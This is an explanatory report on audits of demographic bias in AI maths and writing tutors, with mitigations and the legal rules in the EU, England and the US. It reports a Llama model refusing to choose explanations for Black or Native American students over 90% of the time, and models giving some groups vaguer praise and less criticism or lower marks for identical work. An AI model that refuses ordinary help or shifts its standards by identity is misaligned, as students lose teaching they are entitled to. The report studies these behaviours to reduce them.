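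### Race, caste and sex

Caste, race and gender made no significant difference in most of Gupta's tests, after a correction for the large number of comparisons. On the entrance-exam problems, GPT-4o-mini's explanations differed by 0.00 SD between students from the general category and students from Scheduled Castes, historically the most excluded group. In one exception, GPT-4o's explanations of the competition mathematics were 0.31 SD simpler for partly Hispanic students than for white students.

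Weissburg and colleagues also found smaller differences by race and sex than by income or disability. But their scores leave out refusals, which leave a student worse off than an explanation half a grade too simple would. In the choosing task, Llama refused to pick any explanation for Black or Native American students more than 90% of the time, and less than 20% of the time for every other label.

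A reading score can also miss differences in what a model's feedback covers. Tan and colleagues looked for these in feedback on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. They had GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models comment on each essay several times, changing only one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation".

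The researchers then identified the words that appeared unusually often with each label. Compared with feedback for white students, feedback for Black students contained more praise, such as "great" and "powerful", and fewer words used for criticism, such as "unclear", "claim" and "evidence". English learners got more comments about spelling and verb tenses and fewer about their arguments. For students with a learning disability, the models often suggested shorter, simpler sentences. Because the essays were identical, the same weak argument could draw a comment for one student and go unmentioned for another.

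To measure the size of these shifts, Tan and colleagues calculated how much of the feedback consisted of each label's 20 most distinctive words. For the label "Black", the share rose from 1.0% when the model had no description of the student to about 2.9% when it had the label. For English learners, it rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. The researchers chose the words from the same feedback they then measured, so some increase was almost certain. The pattern of more praise and less criticism is better evidence than the exact percentages, because the themes were similar in all four models.

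When names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily replaced the labels, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to mathematics. The two essay topics were community service and a supposed face on Mars. For race and gender labels, only 24% to 38% of the most distinctive words were the same across both topics, compared with 63% to 72% for labels about achievement or learning needs. The stereotypes about race and gender therefore seem to depend on the topic. A model has little opportunity to mention a student's "cultural background" when teaching how to add fractions, but it could withhold criticism in any subject.

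### Whether simpler text means easier mathematics

The mean grade level has the same weakness as the Flesch–Kincaid formula alone, because a writer can simplify the wording without changing the mathematics. Gupta and colleagues accept part of this objection. They argue only that the level shouldn't depend on identity, and make no claim about which level is best for learning.

Their own example shows how little the score captures. Qwen explained a problem about a lamp and a capacitor connected to an alternating current at grade 18.7 for a high-income IIT student and at grade 8.4 for a disabled, low-income student at a state college. The researchers had limited both replies to 512 tokens. The first quickly reached the answer, 60°, but the second began by defining a capacitor and hit the limit before finishing the solution.

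Losing the end of the solution probably matters more than the simpler sentences, but the reading score doesn't measure it. The score also doesn't reflect a physics error in both explanations, including the harder one at grade 18.7. Qwen calculated the capacitor's voltage by subtracting the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200, but alternating voltages in this circuit don't subtract that way, and the correct value is about 173 volts.

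The choosing task largely avoids this problem when the explanations are worked mathematics problems, because the levels then reflect the difficulty of the mathematics. Weissburg and colleagues ran this test with competition problems. In intermediate algebra, one problem from the easiest level is to find the positive whole number n that makes n/2 + 18/n smallest (the answer is 6), while one from the hardest is to find the remainder when one long polynomial is divided by another.

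The patterns were similar to those for news articles. Gupta's largest income effect, 0.81 SD, also came from choosing among problems like these, when Qwen had to answer as if it were the student. So labels can influence which problems a model selects as well as how it phrases an explanation. But models that pick easy texts for experts may also pick easy problems for them, so choosing an easy problem doesn't always mean the model has assumed low ability.

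### Conversations of several turns

A tutor also has to respond to mistakes, which neither task tests. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) had five LLM tutors, including GPT-5-mini, teach a simulated student in conversations of up to ten turns. Another LLM always played the student, and only the tutor's instructions changed, for example from "a Grade 9 female student" to "a Grade 9 male student".

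A third LLM checked every message from the tutor for five things:

- whether it identified the student's mistake
- whether it avoided giving away the answer
- whether it broke the problem into steps
- whether it gave the student something specific to do next
- whether its tone was neither discouraging nor falsely positive

Three people scored 180 of the same messages, and the LLM mostly agreed with them.

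For each pair of labels, the researchers calculated a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means neither group did better overall. They treated 0.10 as large enough to matter. At 0.10, about 55% of the questions on which the two students' scores differ favour one group and 45% favour the other, with larger differences counting for more.

The three biggest gaps were all in physics. A DeepSeek model had gaps of 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration background, and GPT-5-mini had a gap of 0.21 for first language. Gaps by gender and income were generally smaller. In mathematics, labels mainly affected whether the tutor broke the problem into steps (gaps of up to 0.14) and whether it gave the student a next step (up to 0.17).

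Zhao and colleagues ignored the minus signs before averaging, so the results don't show which students got worse teaching, and random variation can't cancel out. If only 80 questions produced different scores for the two students, chance alone would give an average gap of about 0.10. With 20 such questions, it would give about 0.20. GPT-5-mini answered only 150 physics questions, and many of those conversations probably got equal scores, so its smaller gaps could easily be noise.

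In mathematics, extra training as a tutor roughly doubled a Qwen model's first-language gap, from 0.07 to 0.14. Chance is a less likely explanation for this result because the open models worked through 907 questions. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained to tutor well will teach all students equally well.

### When the model also has the student's results

Most of the audits give a model a label but no evidence of what the student knows. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested models given both. Six models acted as school counsellors and answered multiple-choice questions about 900 short descriptions of students. The researchers presented each description with 14 different labels and once with just "a student", collecting 243,000 answers in total.

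Some descriptions contained only the label. Others added vague remarks, such as "hardworking and engaged in class", or facts such as marks and attendance. The researchers converted the answers to a four-point scale and measured how much each label changed the rating compared with the rating for "a student".

Given only a label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower than those of "a student", and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher. Across all the labels, the average shift was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete facts. For labels about income and class, adding average marks and attendance reduced the average shift from 0.31 to 0.08.

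This is the best evidence in these audits that information about a student's work can replace assumptions based on a label. Gupta and colleagues call their results a lower bound because real tutors have more information that could introduce bias. But information about what the student has done may well reduce the bias instead.

Facts about a student didn't make every model fair, though. DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings still moved by an average of 0.29 points when it was told the student's marks were average. In one question, the models had to decide whether a student's difficulties came from lack of effort or from outside circumstances. They blamed lack of effort more for immigrant students than for "a student" when the description was vaguely positive, but less when it included average marks and attendance.

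The models also rated immigrant students 0.34 points lower for gifted programmes when given only the label. The experiment tested counselling, but a tutor that underestimates a student in this way could set work that is too easy. A student's working on a fractions problem is better evidence than marks and attendance, so a tutor might judge students more accurately, but the experiment didn't test this.

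### Marking identical answers

A tutor has to judge a student's answer before it can respond well. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether writing style affects that judgement. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each one with grammatical errors, in slang and in the style of a non-native speaker. One mathematics answer became "2x is becoming 8". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked every version out of ten and were explicitly told to ignore style.

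Both models gave the rewritten essays lower scores despite being told to ignore style, by as much as 1.9 points for slang and 1.35 for non-native phrasing. Some of this drop may have occurred because the rewriting made arguments less clear, since an essay is harder to separate from its style than an equation is.

In mathematics, only one of six comparisons was significant. Qwen took off an average of 0.4 points for non-native phrasing (p = 0.017). If style made no difference, six tests would still produce at least one result this strong about 10% of the time. The models also gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics, which left little room for a difference to appear.

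The same problem is more serious in *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a study presented at the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting. Eight models marked two sets of maths work, 30 times each. The calculations were the same, but one student's mother bought organic quinoa at Whole Foods and the other's bought rice at Dollar General, a discount chain. Both students got four of six answers right, so both should have scored 67%.

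Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the apparently poorer student 10.2 percentage points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo 2.1 points lower. A third model showed no significant difference. The other five gave both students full marks every time.

Those five models passed the test for bias only because they marked the work incorrectly. A tutor that misses two wrong answers out of six can't adapt to what either student knows. The evidence of bias in the other two models is narrow, because it comes from marking the same two pieces of work 30 times, and the results might differ with other work. The lower-income version mentioned a quinceañera, a Latin American celebration of a girl's 15th birthday, so the models may have reacted to ethnicity instead of income.

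### How closely the audits resemble real tutoring

Few students tell a tutor their race and income, but Weissburg's and Tan's teams both argue that models can infer this information from names and writing style, and that school software may supply it from student records. Weaker cues seem to have weaker effects, though. The results for names in Tan's study were small and noisy, and GPT-5-mini's gaps in Zhao's study were smaller with names than with explicit labels. The audits probably overstate the effect on a student who types only a maths question.

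The instructions may also encourage stereotyping. Weissburg and colleagues told the model to choose an explanation "based on your estimation of their abilities" but gave it only a label, so it had to guess. They argue that this resembles a first conversation, when a tutor knows very little, and that even a guess the tutor later corrects could delay useful teaching.

That is a reasonable defence, but it means the test only reveals a model's assumptions when it has to guess, and doesn't measure how often it guesses in ordinary use. Other experiments suggest that models can treat users differently without an explicit request. In the MIT study, placing a biography before each question was enough to make Claude 3 Opus less accurate for some users.

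A bigger problem is that most of these audits used models from 2024 or earlier, and none included the leading models of late 2026. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the models in Tan's study are commonly used in school tools such as MagicSchool, but that the study didn't include newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.8. Tan and colleagues argue that bigger models alone won't eliminate the bias, because biased associations have persisted across earlier generations.

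The counselling study used newer models and had mixed results. Only one of the 14 labels had a significant overall effect on GPT-5.2's ratings. Of the six models, Grok 4.1 Fast had the widest gap between poorer and affluent students. A newer model can evidently be much fairer, but a developer has to test it to find out whether it is.

The developer would also have to test the finished product, because the instructions built into a tutor can change how the underlying model behaves. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vinodh and colleagues that found demographic bias in tutors in commercial use.

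None of these audits involved real students, so the harm to learning is unknown. Slightly simpler wording may do no harm, and it helped weaker readers in the MATHia experiment. A tutor is much more likely to hold a student back by refusing to help, leaving a solution unfinished or failing to point out a mistake, and readability scores don't detect any of these.

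## Ways to adapt without stereotyping, and the rules that apply

Developers can make stereotyping less likely by changing what a tutor knows about a student, what it may do with that information, and how they check its replies. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on tutoring, so much of the evidence comes from related uses of AI such as marking, counselling and hiring.

### Two instructions and one wrong answer

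Suppose a student answers 2 to the problem 3/4 − 1/3. She probably subtracted the top numbers and then the bottom numbers, which gives 2/1. The right answer is 5/12, because 3/4 is 9/12 and 1/3 is 4/12.

An instruction that adapts by label might read:

> The student is a 12-year-old girl from a low-income family who speaks Urdu at home. Explain the problem in a way that suits her background and ability.

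This is less exaggerated than it looks, since Gupta and colleagues asked in one of their audit prompts for an explanation "suitable for this student's background and learning level".

An instruction that adapts by evidence might read:

> The student calculated 3/4 − 1/3 and got 2. She has correctly subtracted fractions with the same denominator three times. Ask how she got 2 before you explain anything. Give one hint at a time. Then set another problem with different denominators. Go back to an easier skill only if her answers show she needs it, then return to this one.

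With the label instruction, the tutor still receives the answer 2, and a good model may well spot the mistake. But the model must also match her ability, and the instruction provides only her background as a guide. Based on the audits, it might simplify the wording, reply in Urdu or move her to 3/4 − 1/4, which she can already do. If the developer changed the label to a boy from a rich family, the reply could change even though the mistake is the same.

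With the evidence instruction, the tutor asks how she got 2. If she took 1 from 3 and 3 from 4, it can ask whether 2 is more or less than the 3/4 she started with, then help her find a common denominator. The next problem could be 4/5 − 1/2. Her old method gives 3/3, or 1, and the right answer is 3/10, so her answer will show whether she has changed her method. If she says she typed the wrong number and meant 5/12, the tutor can skip the explanation.

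### Asking before explaining

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for England, states that before explaining, a product should ask the student to attempt a first step, describe their current understanding or answer a question about part of the problem.

The evidence that this reduces bias is indirect. In the counselling study, models relied much less on labels when they also had marks and attendance. General remarks from a teacher were a poor substitute for these records. Adamczyk and colleagues found that when a description was vaguely negative, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", models rated nearly every labelled group higher than "a student" with the same description. For gifted programmes, the difference for African American boys was 0.56 points on the four-point scale. So a developer should fill the learner profile with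 answers and working, and leave out comments about attitude.

Asking requires an extra message from the student, and the tutors supervising LearnLM found that students lose patience with too many questions. Under the standards, products should also not show complete worked examples by default, and should show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. This partly conflicts with the evidence that novices learn more from worked examples than from practice. A tutor could reconcile the two by treating one failed first step as a genuine attempt, but a stricter reading would withhold worked examples from the students who need them most.

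### Leaving identity out of the profile

The simplest safeguard is to withhold a student's race, sex, nationality and income from the model. Tan and colleagues provide good evidence that this would remove most of the effect they found in essay feedback. Stating a label often changed the feedback about ten times as much as the student writers' real characteristics did. Labels that look neutral aren't harmless either. With the label "White", words typical of feedback to Black students were about a third more common than with no label.

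A tutor doesn't need these labels if it has better information. Sparks describes a fifth-grade teacher in Texas, Katrina Sacurom, who built an AI writing coach and avoids giving it students' backgrounds. She gives it her marking criteria and a specific goal, such as helping a student who usually writes one to three sentences work up to four or five. The equivalent in mathematics would be a list of the skills a student has and hasn't shown.

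One objection is that models infer identity even without labels. Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving tutors a student's name but no label. The average gap between students was about 0.07 in mathematics, below the 0.10 that they treat as meaningful, but 0.14 in physics. Llama 3.1 8B had almost no gaps with explicit labels but gaps of up to 0.21 with names. Chance inflates these figures, as it does those for labels, but they are still a reason to leave names out too. Software can add the student's name to a greeting after the model has written the reply.

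Spelling and dialect are harder to remove. *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models* (Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested LiveHint AI, Carnegie Learning's maths tutor, with simulated students. *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (Digital Promise, 2025), a guest post by Carnegie Learning's director of AI engineering, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely to use simpler language and add explanations when a message contained typos or slang. Typos are evidence of how well a student types, and perhaps of their English, but not of their mathematical ability.

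*DAIQ* (2025) reports that models infer demographic traits even from neutral questions, and that a prompt encouraging them to abstain substantially reduces this. But the probe experiments found internal estimates that models rarely revealed when asked, so a model may still act on its guesses after it stops stating them.

So the objection is right that leaving out a learner's identity doesn't guarantee equal treatment. But that is a weak reason to include it, because explicit labels usually have larger effects than hints.

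The other objection is that some students need an accommodation, which a tutor can't provide if it doesn't know about the disability. But the tutor often needs to know only what to change, so a profile can contain "read problems aloud" instead of "dyslexia". The label "learning disability" led the models in Tan's study to expect less of students, while a setting for reading aloud gives a model much less to stereotype. Someone has to turn each diagnosis into settings, ideally with the student. This works less well for dyscalculia, because the right help depends on which number skills are affected.

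### Telling the model to ignore identity

A developer might instead keep the labels and instruct the model to treat everyone fairly. The results of experiments on this are mixed.

The marking study is the closest to tutoring. Jadhav and colleagues told the models to ignore style, but the models still marked essays down for it. The researchers never ran the test without that instruction, so we don't know whether it reduced the penalty.

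Experiments outside education did make that comparison. In *RupeeBias* (2026), a fairness instruction reduced demographic differences in most models' salary estimates. In English, it had almost no effect on DeepSeek V3.2 and made GLM 5.1 more biased.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested three anti-bias prompts on four models that assessed mortgage applications. Without such a prompt, models cited the vague reason "Other" significantly more often for applicants from minority neighbourhoods in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group. One anti-bias prompt raised this number to 35, and another raised it to 29. Qwen 2.5 7B replaced specific reasons, which an applicant could act on, with "Other". A tutor that reacted similarly would replace specific feedback, such as "the denominators have to match", with vague praise, such as "good effort".

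Hiring experiments suggest that an instruction to be fair might work in a developer's test but fail in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), anti-bias instructions reduced bias to almost zero when the prompts were simple. When the researchers added a real company's name, location and culture, the same models became substantially biased despite the instructions. A tutor's prompt is also long and detailed, so a developer would have to test the instruction in the finished product, though removing the label is more dependable than asking a model to disregard it.

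### Keeping the mathematics demanding

A developer can keep a tutor from quietly lowering its standards by fixing the skill a student has to reach and letting the model adjust only the help it gives. The Taipei course similarly required a minimum number of harder problems in each module, so a capable student whom the program had underestimated would still get a chance to correct the estimate.

Both groups in the Taipei trial had the rule, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The rule also has a drawback, because a student who can't yet multiply will learn little from being kept on algebra. The tutor must therefore be allowed to go back to an earlier skill, based on the student's answers and with a plan for returning to algebra. A developer can check whether the tutor follows the rule by recording the skill and difficulty of every problem, which is more informative than a readability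 score.

### Letting students see and correct their profile

A student who can read "not ready for fractions" in their profile can challenge it. The tutor's best response is to set a fractions problem rather than simply accept the student's correction, because students misjudge themselves too. For preferences, the student's word should be enough. The Carnegie Learning post reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to switch to Spanish when a simulated student mentioned being Spanish, and suggests letting students choose their language.

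Mistakes in a profile may matter. Zhao and colleagues gave some tutors the wrong gender for a simulated student. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gaps between girls and boys were larger than with the correct gender. For Qwen in mathematics, the gap rose from 0.07 to 0.24.

But a visible profile can show only what the software has stored, not an estimate the model forms during a conversation, so students could approve an accurate profile and still get replies based on a stereotype. Younger children may also struggle to judge whether a list of skills is right, so a teacher or parent would need to check it.

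### Testing replies and comparing results

A developer can audit the finished tutor for such replies fairly cheaply. Zhao and colleagues' tests of GPT-5-mini used about 101 million tokens across 572 questions. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, that would cost about $200, not counting the cost of the model that scored the replies.

A quick check with one or two students isn't enough. Tan and colleagues needed about 300 essays per label before the pattern in the feedback stabilized, and 600 before all of the 20 most distinctive words were statistically reliable. A developer also has to repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes. Zhao and colleagues warn that passing their test doesn't certify a tutor as fair, because the test uses simulated students and a few coarse labels.

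Comparing real students' results by group can reveal harm that no simulation would, but it requires many students. A developer needs about 3,100 in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 SD between two equal-sized groups. A randomised trial needs about 12,500 to have the same chance of detecting a 0.1 SD difference in how much a tutor helps each group. Adjusting for earlier test scores would reduce both numbers. Carnegie Learning has connected LiveHint AI to UpGrade, its platform for large randomised trials, which makes such comparisons more practical.

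The developer also needs to know which group each student belongs to, while keeping that information from the tutor. The developer can do both by storing the group data in a separate database that the model cannot access.

Human reviewers catch wrong answers and unkind remarks, but they are poor at catching unequal treatment because they usually read one reply at a time. A very simple explanation for one girl may look sensible. The problem becomes visible only when hundreds of replies are compared and girls turn out to get simpler explanations than boys who made the same mistakes. Reviewers can also share the model's stereotypes.

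A better method is to give reviewers a mixed sample of replies and hide who received them. The three people who checked the scoring for Zhao and colleagues did this, and they needed four workshops to agree on what counted as good tutoring. Careful review takes a lot of work, so few schools could do it for every product they buy.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses, including four in education: admissions and placement, evaluating learning outcomes, deciding what level of education someone can access, and detecting cheating in tests. The second matters most for tutors. It covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer" learning, as quoted in a presentation from Media and Learning (2026). Read literally, that includes any school tutor that estimates what students know and uses the estimate to choose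 the next problem.

The Commission seems to read it more narrowly. The examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, its official guide, depend largely on whether the results affect grades or placement:

| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports help teachers decide final grades | Yes |
| Tool that places new students in beginner, intermediate or advanced classes | Yes |
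| Language app that students choose to use and that leads to no qualification | No |
| Learning companion that adapts pace and format for students with dyslexia, autism or ADHD, with no role in grading | No |

These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which are not yet final. The guidelines also limit the education category to systems used in or for educational institutions, so a tutor that a family buys for home use would usually fall outside it.

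The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list that do only minor tasks, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, according to the text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. Keeping a learner profile therefore makes it harder for a listed tutor to qualify for an exemption. A company that thinks its listed system is exempt has to document why and register the system.

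None of these duties applies yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the education uses. The amendments also extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make it easier to compare results by group.

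From December 2027, the Act might address a tutor that gives one group simpler explanations if the tutor's results count towards grades, because developers of high-risk systems will have to assess risks to fundamental rights and check their data for bias. Under the Commission's examples, these requirements would probably not apply to a tutor that students use only for practice, although the simpler explanations would do most of their harm during practice.

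### England's standards and the plan for disadvantaged pupils

The Department for Education's standards, last updated on 19 January 2026, cover practice tutors as well as marking tools. Under the standards, developers should test products with a diverse and realistic range of users, and test each new version before release. A product should store what students type only if it is directly relevant to their learning or needed for monitoring. This should keep much personal information out of the profile.

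The standards don't specifically ask developers to compare replies to otherwise identical students. A tutor could therefore pass if it worked acceptably for every tester, even if it gave some groups simpler explanations. The standards' practical requirements are also still being developed, and the department is collecting examples to illustrate them, according to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*.

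The standards are backed by a stronger law, the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination by characteristics including sex, disability and race (which covers nationality). Schools must also consider how to eliminate such discrimination. A tutor that taught girls less because they were girls could breach the Act, but someone would have to notice first, and each student sees only the replies the tutor gives her. Income isn't a protected characteristic, although it produced some of the largest differences in the audits.

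That gap matters for the British government's plan, reported by Tes, to provide AI tutors to disadvantaged pupils. The government can use disadvantage to decide who gets a tutor without mentioning it in the tutor's instructions. But a developer who knows that every user is disadvantaged might write this into the standing instructions, which would apply the label to every pupil in the programme. Before buying a tutor, the government could ask for a test that compares the tutor's replies with and without the word "disadvantaged" in its instructions.

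### Civil rights and student privacy in the United States

American civil-rights law applies to schools more than to software. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Title IX does the same for sex in education, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act for disability. A public school could be breaking the law if its AI tutor taught students less because they were labelled Hispanic.

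Proving discrimination would be difficult. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, and it isn't clear whose intention a model's behavior would reflect. A school that put race in the tutor's instructions would be easier to challenge than one whose tutor had reacted to names. None of these laws covers income, and a tutor sold directly to families may involve no federal money.

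Privacy law regulates student data but not how a tutor teaches. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) restricts what schools disclose from education records and lets parents inspect the records and request corrections. A learner profile that a company keeps for a school could count as such a record. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires parental consent before online services collect personal information from children under 13. These laws might keep a label out of a profile or help a parent find one, but a tutor could comply with both and still give simpler explanations to students with certain names.

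### What tutoring products disclose

Since the law leaves so much unchecked, schools depend heavily on what companies publish. Carnegie Learning's disclosure about LiveHint AI is unusually specific. The tutor receives the problem a student is working on and the curriculum's vocabulary, and in 2025 the company was working to add more information about students' usage and performance. The company launched the tutor only in districts that had approved it, sent parents opt-out letters and offered a version without generative AI. It worked with researchers at three universities on the bias test, and they published the results.

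UPchieve, an American tutoring charity, tested models for racial bias before it built AI features. *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* explains UPchieve's worry that a model judging students' skills might be influenced by how they write. Third Space Learning, which makes a spoken maths tutor called Skye, has published its answers to England's standards in *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards*. Schools can question these answers, but they are the company's assessment of its own product.

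Eedi, Khan Academy and OpenAI, which make the larger products, have published more about the student information their tutors use than about whether those tutors treat students equally. A school can use these disclosures to work out what a tutor might react to, but it would need audit results for the version its students use to find out whether the tutor does react.
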